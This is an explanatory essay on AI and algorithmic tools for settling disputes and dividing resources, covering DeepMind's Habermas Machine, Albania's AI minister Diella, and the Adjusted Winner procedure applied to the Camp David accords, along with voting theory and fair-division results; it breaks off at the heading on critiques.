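# Using AI to settle political disputes and divide resources: the proposals, the experiments and their problems

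## What it means for a machine to settle a dispute or divide a resource

Using artificial intelligence to settle a dispute or divide a resource means giving a computer system part of the work that mediators, judges, committees and officials do now. Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, built the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that members of a divided group are likely to accept. Another DeepMind team trained a system to design rules for sharing money. Transplant services use scoring formulas to rank patients waiting for organs. In September 2025 the Albanian government gave the title of minister to Diella, a virtual assistant it put in charge of public tenders.

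The people who develop these systems usually start from the problems that arise when humans do the job. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They write that collective deliberation can be "slow, difficult to scale, and unequally attentive to different voices", and claim that their own method is "time-efficient, fair, scalable". In an essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, members of the same team write that broad participation, real discussion and political equality tend to limit one another, and that a machine mediator might ease the conflict by serving many people at once and treating them evenly.

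Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presents Diella, the country's AI-generated minister, as a way to fight corruption. Arab News' *Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes him as saying that Diella "has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania", and the German broadcaster DW reports that he promised "100% incorruptible" tenders.

### Three roles, by how much power each hands over

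In mediation, a third party helps the disputants reach an agreement that they remain free to refuse. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade-law commission, says in its notes on mediation that the parties usually develop their own solutions and may end the process at any time. A Commonwealth legal manual describes the mediator as a neutral who seeks a settlement but cannot impose one. An AI mediator in this sense proposes terms that any party can reject. It can still influence the result, since whoever drafts the text decides what the parties argue about.

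In arbitration, the disputants must accept the arbitrator's decision. Pepperdine University's *Arbitration vs. Mediation* distinguishes the two mainly by who makes the final decision, since an arbitrator applies the law to the facts and issues an award, while a mediator decides nothing.

Designing an allocation rule falls between the two. Such a rule sets how much of a limited resource each claimant gets, given stated facts about the claimants. A machine can draft the rule and people can decide whether to adopt it, as in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), where players tried two ways of sharing out a common fund and then voted for the one they wanted to play under again. People consent to the rule as a whole, so someone who voted for it, or who lives under a government that adopted it, may have no way to refuse the result in their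 own case.

A system can also move from one role to another without any change to its software. If an official signs every recommendation without reading it, the system is in effect making the decisions. In El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), Rama says that the government is delegating only the fast processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Diella's job title doesn't show whether this is true, which depends on how often officials depart from its output.

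### An objective, some inputs, and someone who chose them

A system's fairness is harder to check than its speed, because somebody first has to say what counts as fair. For every system that settles disputes or divides resources, people choose an objective, which is the quantity its builders want it to maximize, and inputs, which are the facts it works from.

Take an invented village whose reservoir supplies 120 units of water a day to three households. Household A has two members, B has three and C has seven. Last year A used half of the water, B a twelfth and C the rest. Three rules suggest themselves:

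| Rule | A | B | C | Fact the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 40 | 40 | 40 | Number of households |
| Need (10 units per person) | 20 | 30 | 70 | Number of people |
| Past use | 60 | 10 | 50 | Last year's meter readings |

A computer can apply any of these rules without error, but its accuracy is no reason to prefer one rule over another. Even dividing by need requires someone to decide what to count, such as people, livestock or dry fields.

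In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the computer scientist Sanmay Das (2022) looks at how real institutions make such choices and picks out three principles based on people's welfare: give to those who are worst off now, to those who will be best off afterwards, or to those who will gain most. In the village, these could easily favour three different farms: the one with the driest field, the one with the best soil, and the one where another ten units would save the crop. Das's example of the greatest-gain principle is wartime triage, in which medics pass over patients who will recover anyway and patients nobody can save. He argues that none of the principles is right everywhere, and that computer scientists have mostly avoided the question by borrowing a few measures from economics, such as the sum of everyone's welfare or the welfare of the worst-off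 person.

Das wants designers to answer four questions: what counts as a good outcome, how each person would fare under each possible allocation, which allocation does best within the limits that fairness sets, and what incentives the arrangement creates. In the village, problems with incentives would appear within a year. A household could get a larger share next time by leaving its taps running under the past-use rule, or by registering a relative who lives elsewhere under the need rule. Das cites reports from Los Angeles of people misstating facts about themselves to improve their scores for homelessness services. He also warns that a "veneer of objectivity" can hide biases in the objective.

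### Efficient, envy-free, equal

Economists have exact terms for some of what people mean by a good division. A division is Pareto efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. All three village rules are efficient as long as every household can use more water, since an extra unit for A has to come from B or C. A plan that left 15 usable units in the reservoir for no reason would be inefficient. But giving all 120 units to A would be efficient too, because efficiency depends on whether water is wasted, not on who gets it.

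A division is envy-free if no party would rather have another party's share. When everybody wants more of a single good, only equal shares are envy-free. The need rule fails this test because A would rather have C's 70 units. Many people would answer that A has no grounds for complaint, since C has seven people to feed. Das similarly points out that the mathematics of fair division typically gives all claimants equal priority, while the argument over organs or shelter beds is about who should have priority and why.

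Envy-freeness is more useful when there are several goods and tastes differ. A division is envy-free if each person is at least as happy with their own share as with anyone else's, but it may still be inefficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) takes an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, in which Ann has ten apples and two oranges and Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. If Ann eats only apples and Bob only oranges, neither envies the other, yet both would gain by swapping her two oranges for his three apples.

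The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large group has everything. It equals the sum of the gaps between every pair of shares, divided by the product of the average share and the square of the number of parties. Under the need rule, the gaps are 10, 40 and 50, which sum to 100, and the divisor is 40 × 9 = 360, so the coefficient is about 0.28. The past-use rule produces the same three gaps and therefore the same coefficient, although it favours quite different people. Koster and colleagues' most unequal game gave four players 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, a coefficient of 0.38, which they compare to that of present-day Russia.

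The choice of unit matters as much as the formula. Equal shares score 0 if one counts households, but 0.28 if one counts the twelve villagers, because each member of A then has 20 units and each member of C has fewer than 6. The need rule scores 0.28 by household and 0 by person. An instruction to "minimise inequality" would select one rule or the other depending on which unit the specification names, and few villagers would ever read that line. Adding more measures would not resolve the choice. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) derives impossibility results for measures of fairness between groups, and finds that such measures conflict in practice when a social worker assigns people to services with limited places.

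### How a system learns an objective

When nobody can write down the best rule, engineers can have a system search for one through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The system's policy is a set of adjustable numbers that determines what it does in each situation. After the system tries an action, a formula or another program calculates a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make actions with higher rewards more likely. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes one common method, the policy gradient, as improvement by small steps. In the village, the action would be a division of the water, and the reward might be the size of the harvest. Koster and colleagues used votes as the reward. Training against live players would have taken too long and cost too much, so they built virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people behave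 and vote in the game, and rewarded the system for winning their votes. They chose this "democratic objective" to avoid building in researchers' own values. It reduces the researchers' say over the content of the rule, but they still decided that a majority should settle the matter.

Some qualities come with no ready-made number, such as whether a statement does justice to both sides. For these, engineers train a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like a given output. People look at two outputs and pick one, many times over. The model gives each output a score *r*, and, in the standard form that *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers the first output:

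P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two options have equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring option to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that people made, and reinforcement learning then uses the scores in place of people's judgments. The scores therefore measure approval among the people who made the comparisons. Preferences vary between people, and this variation is the main difficulty in a political dispute. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) recounts how evidence of it led researchers to move from a single generic scorer towards personal or group-specific ones.

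### When a group has no single ranking

Suppose the three households vote on the water rules, each for its own benefit. A ranks past use first (60 units), then equal shares (40), then need (20). B ranks equal shares first (40), then need (30), then past use (10). C ranks need first (70), then past use (50), then equal shares (40). Now compare the rules in pairs:

- A and B outvote C to prefer equal shares to need.
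- B and C outvote A to prefer need to past use.
- A and C outvote B to prefer past use to equal shares.

Each rule loses to another, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the agenda, because if the village votes on two rules and then votes between the winner and the third, the third always wins. A reward model does not resolve the cycle. It gives each rule a numerical score, and scores cannot run in a circle, so a model that fits these three households' choices equally well must give all three rules the same score.

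In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some cleverer procedure would avoid the trouble. He wanted a social choice rule, a method for turning many people's rankings into one group ranking, that met these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a proper ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking.
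- No single person's strict preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their views of a third.

Arrow proved that with three or more options no rule meets all five conditions. The proof applies to software as well as to elections, provided that the method takes rankings as input and produces a ranking.

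The theorem leaves a good deal open, because a designer may reasonably give up any one of its conditions. People's rankings may vary less than the theorem allows. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if the options lie along a line, such as a low, middling or high water charge, and each voter likes options less the further they are from a favourite, then majority voting among an odd number of voters produces no cycle and picks the middle voter's favourite. Discussion may bring people closer to that pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues with evidence that it sometimes does. This favours mediation, which can change preferences before anyone counts them.

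A designer can also drop the condition about third options. The Borda count does this by awarding points for each place in a voter's ranking. It produces a three-way tie in the village, and in general it gives voters a reason to rank a strong rival last even if they don't think it is the worst option. But keeping the condition rules out any group ranking that rewards envy-freeness, as Fleurbaey's fruit example shows. We can learn whether Ann envies Bob only by asking what she thinks of a third arrangement in which they trade baskets.

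The other way around Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Voters can grade each option as good, acceptable or poor, and the group can judge each option by its middle grade. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, but it works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "acceptable". Voters can also report how strongly they feel, but the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that this does not help unless one can compare those strengths between people. Household A may insist that its orchard matters more to it than C's washing does to C, but nobody can measure both on the same scale. A designer can impose a common scale, for instance by giving every party the same number of points to spread over the issues, but the answer then depends on the assumption that a point means as much to one party as to another.

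## Dividing the Camp David issues by a points procedure

In the 1990s Steven Brams, a political scientist at New York University, and Alan Taylor, a mathematician at Union College, developed Adjusted Winner, a method for settling disputes using a common scale of this kind. Each of the two sides divides 100 points among the disputed issues, and arithmetic determines who gets what. The method uses no machine learning and no data beyond the points, so anyone can check the result by hand.

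Brams and Taylor (1996), in *Applications of the point-allocation procedures*, call the method "eminently practicable" for disputes from divorces to international treaties. Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) report in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that New York University patented the method and licensed it to a firm, and that people have used it in divorce settlements. Its political applications have been reconstructions of past talks and proposals for future ones.

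NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website based on Brams and Taylor's books, explains the steps:

1. The parties agree on a list of issues and on what winning each one would mean.
2. Each side spreads 100 points over the list in secret, according to how much it wants its way on each issue.
3. Each issue goes to the side that put more points on it, and each side adds up its own points for the issues it has won.
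4. The side with the higher total hands issues over until the totals are equal. It starts with the issue on which the ratio of its own points to the other side's is smallest. If handing over a whole issue would overshoot, the two sides split that issue.

A mediator or a computer can do the arithmetic. The procedure is mediation if the parties treat the result as a proposal, and arbitration if they promise beforehand to accept it.

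### The points for Israel and Egypt

In September 1978, US President Jimmy Carter brought Egyptian President Anwar Sadat and Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin to his retreat at Camp David. The summit produced two frameworks, one for peace between Egypt and Israel and one for Palestinian self-rule in the West Bank and Gaza (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Egypt and Israel signed their treaty in March 1979. In *Camp David*, Brams and Togman (1996) used Adjusted Winner to ask whether the agreement was fair.

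FIU's *MGF 1107/ Classroom examples/ Chapter 13*, a mathematics course page from Florida International University, reproduces the points that Brams and Taylor assigned to the two sides:

| Issue | Israel | Egypt | First award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinai Peninsula | 35 | 55 | Egypt |
| Diplomatic recognition of Israel | 10 | 5 | Israel |
| West Bank and Gaza Strip | 20 | 10 | Israel |
| Linkage of the accords to Palestinian autonomy | 10 | 5 | Israel |
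| Israeli recognition of Palestinian rights | 5 | 20 | Egypt |
| Jerusalem | 20 | 5 | Israel |

Israel had captured the Sinai from Egypt in 1967 and valued it as a military buffer and for its oil fields. "Linkage" was the question of whether peace between the two states should depend on a settlement for the Palestinians. Sadat wanted this condition and Begin opposed it.

Egypt's two issues give it 55 + 20 = 75 points, and Israel's four give it 60. Egypt therefore has to hand something over. The ratio of its points to Israel's is 55/35, or about 1.57, for the Sinai and 20/5, or 4, for Palestinian rights, so the Sinai goes first. Giving up all of it would leave Egypt with only 20 points, which means that the two sides must split it. If Egypt keeps a fraction *p*, the totals are equal when

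20 + 55*p* = 60 + 35(1 − *p*)

The solution is *p* = 75/90, or five-sixths. Egypt ends with 20 points for Palestinian rights and 45.8 for its part of the Sinai. Israel keeps its original 60 points and gains 5.8 for the rest of the Sinai, so each side has 65.8.

The order of transfer matters because Israel gains more from some of Egypt's concessions than from others. Israel gains 0.64 of a point for every point Egypt gives up on the Sinai, but only 0.25 for every point Egypt gives up on Palestinian rights. If Egypt had evened the totals by conceding three-fifths of that issue instead, each side would have ended with 63 points.

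### How close the match is

Brams and Togman conclude that the real agreement reflects this result "quite well". Israel returned the Sinai, and Egypt recognised Israel. The treaty went ahead without an agreement on Palestinian autonomy, so Israel prevailed on linkage. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Camp David II* (2000) notes that fifteen years passed before the Palestinians agreed to the self-government offered in the second framework. The Sinai fits less well, because the procedure gave Egypt five-sixths of that issue and Egypt got back all of the land. But Israel's sixth need not be land. Egypt accepted limits on the forces it could station there, and these can be counted as Israel's share because they preserved part of the buffer.

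This is weak evidence that the procedure works. Brams and Taylor chose the points years later, when they knew what the two leaders had signed. The FIU page calls the numbers "hypothetical". They are reasonable guesses, but other reasonable guesses would produce different treaties. For example, if Sadat cared more about the Sinai and less about the Palestinians than Brams and Taylor thought, Egypt's entries might have been 71 for the Sinai and 4 for Palestinian rights, instead of 55 and 20. Israel would then win the issue of Palestinian rights outright, although the real accord acknowledged such rights. The Sinai clause can also be read in several ways, and many agreements can be made to fit if what counts as a sixth of an issue is decided afterwards.

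Brams and Togman also claim that the two sides could probably have reached their agreement faster, and with less of a crisis, by using the procedure. The summit took twelve days and the treaty another six months. According to NYU's website, parties dividing issues instead of goods must first agree on what the issues are and what winning each one means, and this stage is likely to involve "a good deal of hard bargaining." The procedure might therefore have saved little time at Camp David, where this bargaining may have been most of the work.

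### What the arithmetic guarantees

If both sides report their points honestly, the result is efficient, envy-free and equal in points. Aziz and colleagues show why it is efficient by ranking the issues by the ratio of Egypt's points to Israel's: Palestinian rights (4), the Sinai (1.57), the West Bank, recognition and linkage (0.5 each) and Jerusalem (0.25). Adjusted Winner gives Egypt the issues at the top of the ranking and Israel those at the bottom, splitting at most one issue between them. Improving on this result would take a trade that benefits both sides. But anything Egypt could offer has at least as high a ratio as anything it could receive, so in any trade that gained Egypt points, Israel would lose more points than it gained.

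A division that is efficient and gives both sides equal totals is also envy-free, meaning that neither side prefers the other's share. If both totals were below 50 points, each side would value the other's share at more than 50, and both would gain by swapping shares. In an efficient division no swap can benefit both sides, so each must have at least 50 points. Egypt values its own share at 65.8 points and Israel's at 34.2.

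Aziz and colleagues also prove that Adjusted Winner always makes the smaller of the two totals as large as possible. This objective is the familiar principle of doing the best one can for the worse-off party. Efficiency and envy-freeness depend only on how each side compares the issues with one another, but equal totals mean equal gains only if a point is worth as much to Israel as to Egypt. The procedure doesn't ensure this, because it gives each side 100 points however much it has at stake.

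With three parties the guarantee fails. Suppose that three states are dividing a port, an oilfield and a river:

| | Port | Oilfield | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| State B | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| State C | 30 | 30 | 40 |

If A takes the port, B the oilfield and C the river, each has 40 points and the division is efficient. Any other division with equal totals gives everyone less. But A envies B, because A values the oilfield at 50. The argument about swapping fails here because B values the port at only 30 and would refuse to trade. With three parties, a designer can always secure any two of the three properties, but in a case like this has to give up the third.

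The limit to two parties matters at Camp David because three of the six issues concerned the Palestinians, who were not a party. In the table, their rights are something Egypt can win or Israel can withhold. The procedure's guarantees apply only to the parties that assign points, so they do not cover the Palestinians.

### Lying about the points

The guarantees also depend on honest reports, and a side that knows the other's points can gain by lying. NYU's website gives an example in which Carol and Bob are dividing a Matisse and a Picasso. Carol values the Matisse at 75 points and the Picasso at 25, and Bob values them the other way round. If both are honest, each gets the painting they prefer, for 75 points. Suppose Carol knows Bob's numbers and reports 26 for the Matisse and 74 for the Picasso. She still wins the Matisse, but by the reported points she has only 26 to Bob's 75, so Bob has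 to give her about a third of the Picasso. By her true values she ends with about 83 points, and Bob drops to 50.

The same trick works with the Camp David table. Israel could copy Egypt's points with small changes, reporting 54 for the Sinai, 17 for Palestinian rights, 11 for the West Bank and Gaza, and 6 for each of the other three issues. It would still win the same four issues as before, each by one point, but would appear to have won very little, so Egypt would keep only about 58% of the Sinai. Measured by each side's true values, Israel's total would rise from 65.8 points to 74.8, while Egypt's would fall to 51.8.

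Brams and Taylor reply, on the NYU site, that one side will rarely have precise enough information to do this. The Camp David numbers partly support them. If Egypt had really put 53 points on the Sinai and 12 on the West Bank and Gaza, instead of 55 and 10, Israel would have lost the second issue by lying and ended up with about 62 points, compared with 65 if it had been honest. When both sides lie, they can do far worse. If Bob and Carol both use Carol's trick, each wins the painting they like less, for 25 points.

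An honest side, however, always gets at least half of its points, whatever the other side reports. In *Some Results on Adjusted Winner*, Salame, Pacuit and Parikh (2005) say that honesty may not always be the best policy but is the only safe one. A foreign ministry may not settle for safety. Governments employ many people to find out what their rivals want, so the reply about missing information is more convincing for strangers than for two states that have been fighting for thirty years.

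Aziz and colleagues studied what happens when each side knows the other's preferences and can misreport its own. They looked for Nash equilibria, pairs of reports from which neither side could gain by changing its own. If a fixed rule settles ties, Adjusted Winner does not always have an exact equilibrium. But if the sides may report fractions of points, it always has approximate equilibria, in which neither side could gain more than a tiny amount. In the approximate equilibria they construct, one side reports honestly and the other copies its points with minute changes. These changes let the copier get the division it likes best among those that leave the honest side with about 50 points. With the Camp David points, Israel would get about 76 points and Egypt 50 if Israel copied, while Egypt would get about 80 and Israel 50 if Egypt copied.

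Exact equilibria do exist if one chosen side may break ties however it likes. Aziz and colleagues prove that these equilibria are efficient and envy-free by the sides' true preferences. They also prove that the sides' combined true points are at least three-quarters of what they would have been if both had been honest. Because the outcome is efficient, at least one side does as well as it would have under honesty. The other can always secure 50 points by telling the truth, which is at least half of its honest total. Since honesty would have given both sides equal totals, together they get at least three-quarters of the honest sum.

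So lying need not waste much, but it destroys the equality of point totals, which was the procedure's main claim to fairness beyond envy-freeness. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on fair division say that no known procedure is efficient, envy-free and equitable and also leads people to tell the truth.

### Who writes the list

The way the issues are drawn up can change the settlement, even if both sides are honest and their preferences stay the same. According to NYU's website, the issues should be independent, so that winning one does not change what another is worth. Otherwise adding up the points makes no sense. The Camp David issues are not independent. The West Bank and Gaza, linkage and Palestinian rights are all parts of one question, and Israel's recognition of Palestinian rights means much less if Israel also gets what it wants on the territory where most of those rights would apply.

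If a mediator merged the three issues into a single "Palestinian question" and the points stayed the same, each side would have 35 points on it. Egypt would keep the whole Sinai, Israel would prevail on six-sevenths of the Palestinian question, and each side would end with 60 points instead of 65.8. Merging the issues would change who gets a sixth of the Sinai, even though neither leader's preferences had changed.

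In *Fair Division, Adjusted Winner Procedure (AW), and the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict*, Massoud (2000) applied Adjusted Winner to the "final status" issues that Israel and the Palestinians had put off to the end of their talks. He based the points on an original survey, which is better than guessing them. But he had to decide whether to treat security and borders as one issue or two, and he states his result for the case in which they are separate. There are arguments for both choices, since a state's borders affect its security. The negotiators who would have to sign an agreement may also weigh the issues differently from the people surveyed.

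A further difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which issue will have to be split. The NYU site suggests that a mediator announce the proportions without saying which side gets the larger part. Each side then has a reason to agree on a reasonable meaning for five-sixths and one-sixth. The idea is clever, but Egypt and Israel would almost certainly have known who would get most of the Sinai. Bredereck, Briman and colleagues (2026), in *Adjusted Winner*, consider splitting often unrealistic, as with a family heirloom, and propose selling some items and sharing the proceeds. They show that an envy-free result may then be impossible. In a political dispute, the nearest equivalent of a sale is paying one side to give up its claim, and there is evidence on how people react to that.

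### Issues that people refuse to price

The FIU page says that Israel could not relinquish Jerusalem, but the table assigns 20 of Israel's points to Jerusalem and 35 to the Sinai. Taken literally, these points mean that Begin would have given up his whole position on Jerusalem for anything more than four-sevenths of the Sinai. Any set of points implies such exchange rates, but for some issues people may reject the idea that a rate exists.

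Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how people respond to such trades. They ran experiments within surveys of 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All participants opposed compromise on the issue they were asked about. The researchers used the term "moral absolutists" for those who would refuse any trade, however great the benefit to their people. These made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly four-fifths of the refugees. The rest were strongly opposed to a trade but did not rule one out.

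Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the settlers' experiments the versions were:

- **A plain compromise:** Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank and absorb no refugees, and there would be two states.
- **The compromise with a material incentive:** The United States would also pay Israel a billion dollars a year for a hundred years.
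- **The compromise with a symbolic concession:** The Palestinians would also give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

The concession in the third version was meant to have no practical value, because the plain deal already kept the refugees out of Israel. The other experiments followed the same pattern. One offered Palestinian students a deal without sovereignty over East Jerusalem, the same deal plus $1,000 a year for every family, or the same deal plus an Israeli declaration giving up what Israel believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

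When the deal included an incentive, participants who did not treat the issue as sacred were less angry and less supportive of violence, as a bargaining model would predict. Among the moral absolutists, the incentive increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. Some versions of the deal promised a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and these had the same effect on them.

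Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger or disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters, although the average fall in settlers' support for violence was only marginally significant. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would succeed, so they do not seem to have treated the concession as a practical gain.

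These are reactions to imaginary deals, and a person who rejects a trade in a survey may accept one in a real treaty. Earlier laboratory studies had led some psychologists to call such values "pseudosacred", because people gave them up when they were offered enough in return. But Ginges and colleagues asked people with a direct stake in a live conflict about terms close to those under discussion. For Adjusted Winner, the result means that a mediator who sees a gap in the point totals and fills it with aid money may make the agreement less acceptable to the people most likely to fight it.

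A defender of the procedure can reply that parties can still trade sacred values if what they get in return is also sacred. They could add an apology or an act of recognition to the list and give it points. The Camp David list already includes two acts of recognition, and the one concerning Palestinian rights is Egypt's second-highest-scoring issue. The reply is partly right, since the experiments show that people will weigh one sacred loss against another.

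Adjusted Winner produces gains by having each side concede what it values less than the other side does. In the experiments, however, symbolic concessions calmed people because the adversary gave up something it held sacred. An apology that was easy to make would score well under the procedure, because one side would gain a lot and the other would lose little, but it might achieve nothing if the side receiving it knew that it was easy to make.

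The leaders whom Ginges and colleagues quote also wanted certain statements from the other side before bargaining began. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. A mediator who took them at their word would have to secure those statements first, then ask the two sides to assign points only to the remaining issues.

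## The Habermas Machine: writing statements that a divided group will accept

Adjusted Winner can start only after both sides agree on how to describe the issues. The Habermas Machine is meant for the earlier task of finding words that both sides will accept. Members of a group write their views on a political question, and the system drafts a short statement for all of them to endorse. Its developers at DeepMind named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

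The system imitates a caucus mediator, who meets each party privately and then puts a proposal to everyone. The participants never speak to one another.

### From private opinions to a group statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* sets out the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, has five minutes to write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The average opinion was 65 words long.
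2. A large language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, reads one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it. Its scores for the 16 candidates give a predicted ranking for each person.
4. The system holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and puts forward the winner. It repeats the process from step 2 to give the group several statements to choose from.
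5. The participants rate and rank the statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system uses the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. Each person chooses between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. The team trained the statement writer on texts that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on earlier participants' rankings. The "personalised" reward model predicts a person's ranking only from the paragraph they wrote and, later, their critique, so two people who submitted identical text would get identical predicted rankings. When the team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election,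 which relies on these predictions, did most to win people's endorsement, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay that members of the team presented at a Knight Institute workshop in April 2025.

### An election with five voters

A language model that writes 16 compromises will often write the same compromise several times in slightly different words. These near-duplicates can distort a vote, so the voting rule is important. Suppose five people are considering three statements about the voting age. "Trial" would lower it to 16 for local elections only, "Keep" would leave it at 18, and "Lower" would lower it to 16 for all elections.

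| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Lower | Trial | Keep |
| Ben | Trial | Lower | Keep |
| Cara | Trial | Keep | Lower |
| Dev | Keep | Trial | Lower |
| Ella | Keep | Trial | Lower |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, Trial and Keep tie with two votes each. Suppose the language model also writes "Trial with review", the same proposal with a promise to look at the results after five years. Everyone ranks it next to Trial, and Ben slightly prefers it to Trial. Keep still has two first choices, while Trial, Trial with review and Lower have one each. Keep wins, although Ada, Ben and Cara all prefer both versions of the trial to Keep.

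The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If one statement beats every other, it wins. Trial wins because it beats Keep by three votes to two and Lower by four to one. Adding the near-duplicate doesn't change the result, since Trial beats it by four to one. If more people had preferred the version with a review, that version would have won, and the group would still have ended up with a local trial. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones.

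Some rules fail in the opposite direction, by favoring a position simply because the language model wrote more versions of it. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, gives Trial 7 points and Keep 5 in the original election. If the language model adds two weaker versions of Keep, and everyone ranks them just below it, Keep beats Trial by 15 points to 13.

The Schulze method can also rank statements when majorities run in a circle. Suppose three people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 5–2, B beats C by 5–2, and C beats A by 4–3. The method looks for chains of victories and measures each chain by the victory with the fewest votes. A's chain to C, through B, has at least five votes at every step, while C's victory over A has only four, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, because B's only chain to A goes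 through C and includes that same four-vote victory. In effect, the method disregards the narrowest majority in the circle. If all the majorities are the same size, as with the three households dividing their water, the result is still a tie.

### The view of fairness in the counting rule

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, built a predecessor of the Habermas Machine that did not count rankings. It used the reward model's scores as measures of how satisfied each person would be, and combined them with a formula from welfare economics:

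W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here *u* is each person's predicted agreement and α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. When α is 0, the system picks the statement with the highest average agreement, which is the utilitarian version. As α grows towards infinity, only the least satisfied person counts. This is the Rawlsian version, after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. When α is 1, the system uses a separate expression, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. This is the Bernoulli–Nash version, which falls between the other two.

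Suppose four people would give statement S the top score of 7 on a seven-point scale and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give statement T a 5. The utilitarian rule picks S because its average is higher, 5.8 against 5. The Rawlsian rule picks T because its lowest score is 5, against 1 for S. The Bernoulli–Nash rule also picks T, giving it 5 and S about 4.7. But if the dissenter's score for S rose from 1 to 2, S would get about 5.4 under the Bernoulli–Nash rule and win.

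Bakker and colleagues had people rate statements selected under all three rules, and found no reliable difference in average agreement or in the agreement of the least satisfied member. The one clear gap was the reverse of what one would expect, with the least satisfied member agreeing more with the utilitarian rule's statements than with the Rawlsian rule's. The researchers suggest that the statement with the highest predicted average usually appeals to dissenters as well. This probably means that options like S and T rarely occurred together in their tests. The rules can still select different statements, most likely in a group with one bitter opponent.

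The Habermas Machine's rankings avoid a weakness of the earlier approach. As the DeepMind team explains in its Knight Institute essay, combining scores assumes that one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. But the Schulze method treats voters equally by ignoring how much they care, so it picks S over T by four votes to one however strongly the fifth person objects. Any extra consideration for a minority has to come from another part of the process, which in the Habermas Machine is mainly the critiques.

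### The machine against human mediators

The research involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most recruited through an online crowdsourcing platform. For the comparison with human mediators, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as the mediator and received training in writing group statements. In each round, the other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and the mediator earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

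The machine's advantage was real but modest, and its competition was fairly weak. The human mediators were not professionals, and they had no critique round to show them what the group disliked about a draft. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected people's judgments, but they still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for it. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, as it took seconds to write a statement and the humans took several minutes.

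Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, compared the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or were polarising. They also saw none when asked directly whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly, although the one-page summary published with the article lists "perceived fairness" among the qualities that outside judges rated higher.

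Bakker and colleagues tested whether the earlier system was using a group's opinions or just winning approval with sensible paragraphs that anybody would like. They silently left out one or two people's opinions when the system wrote its statements. Those people agreed with them less than the others did, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. So the statements depended on the opinions that went into them.

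### What the critiques and the mediation added

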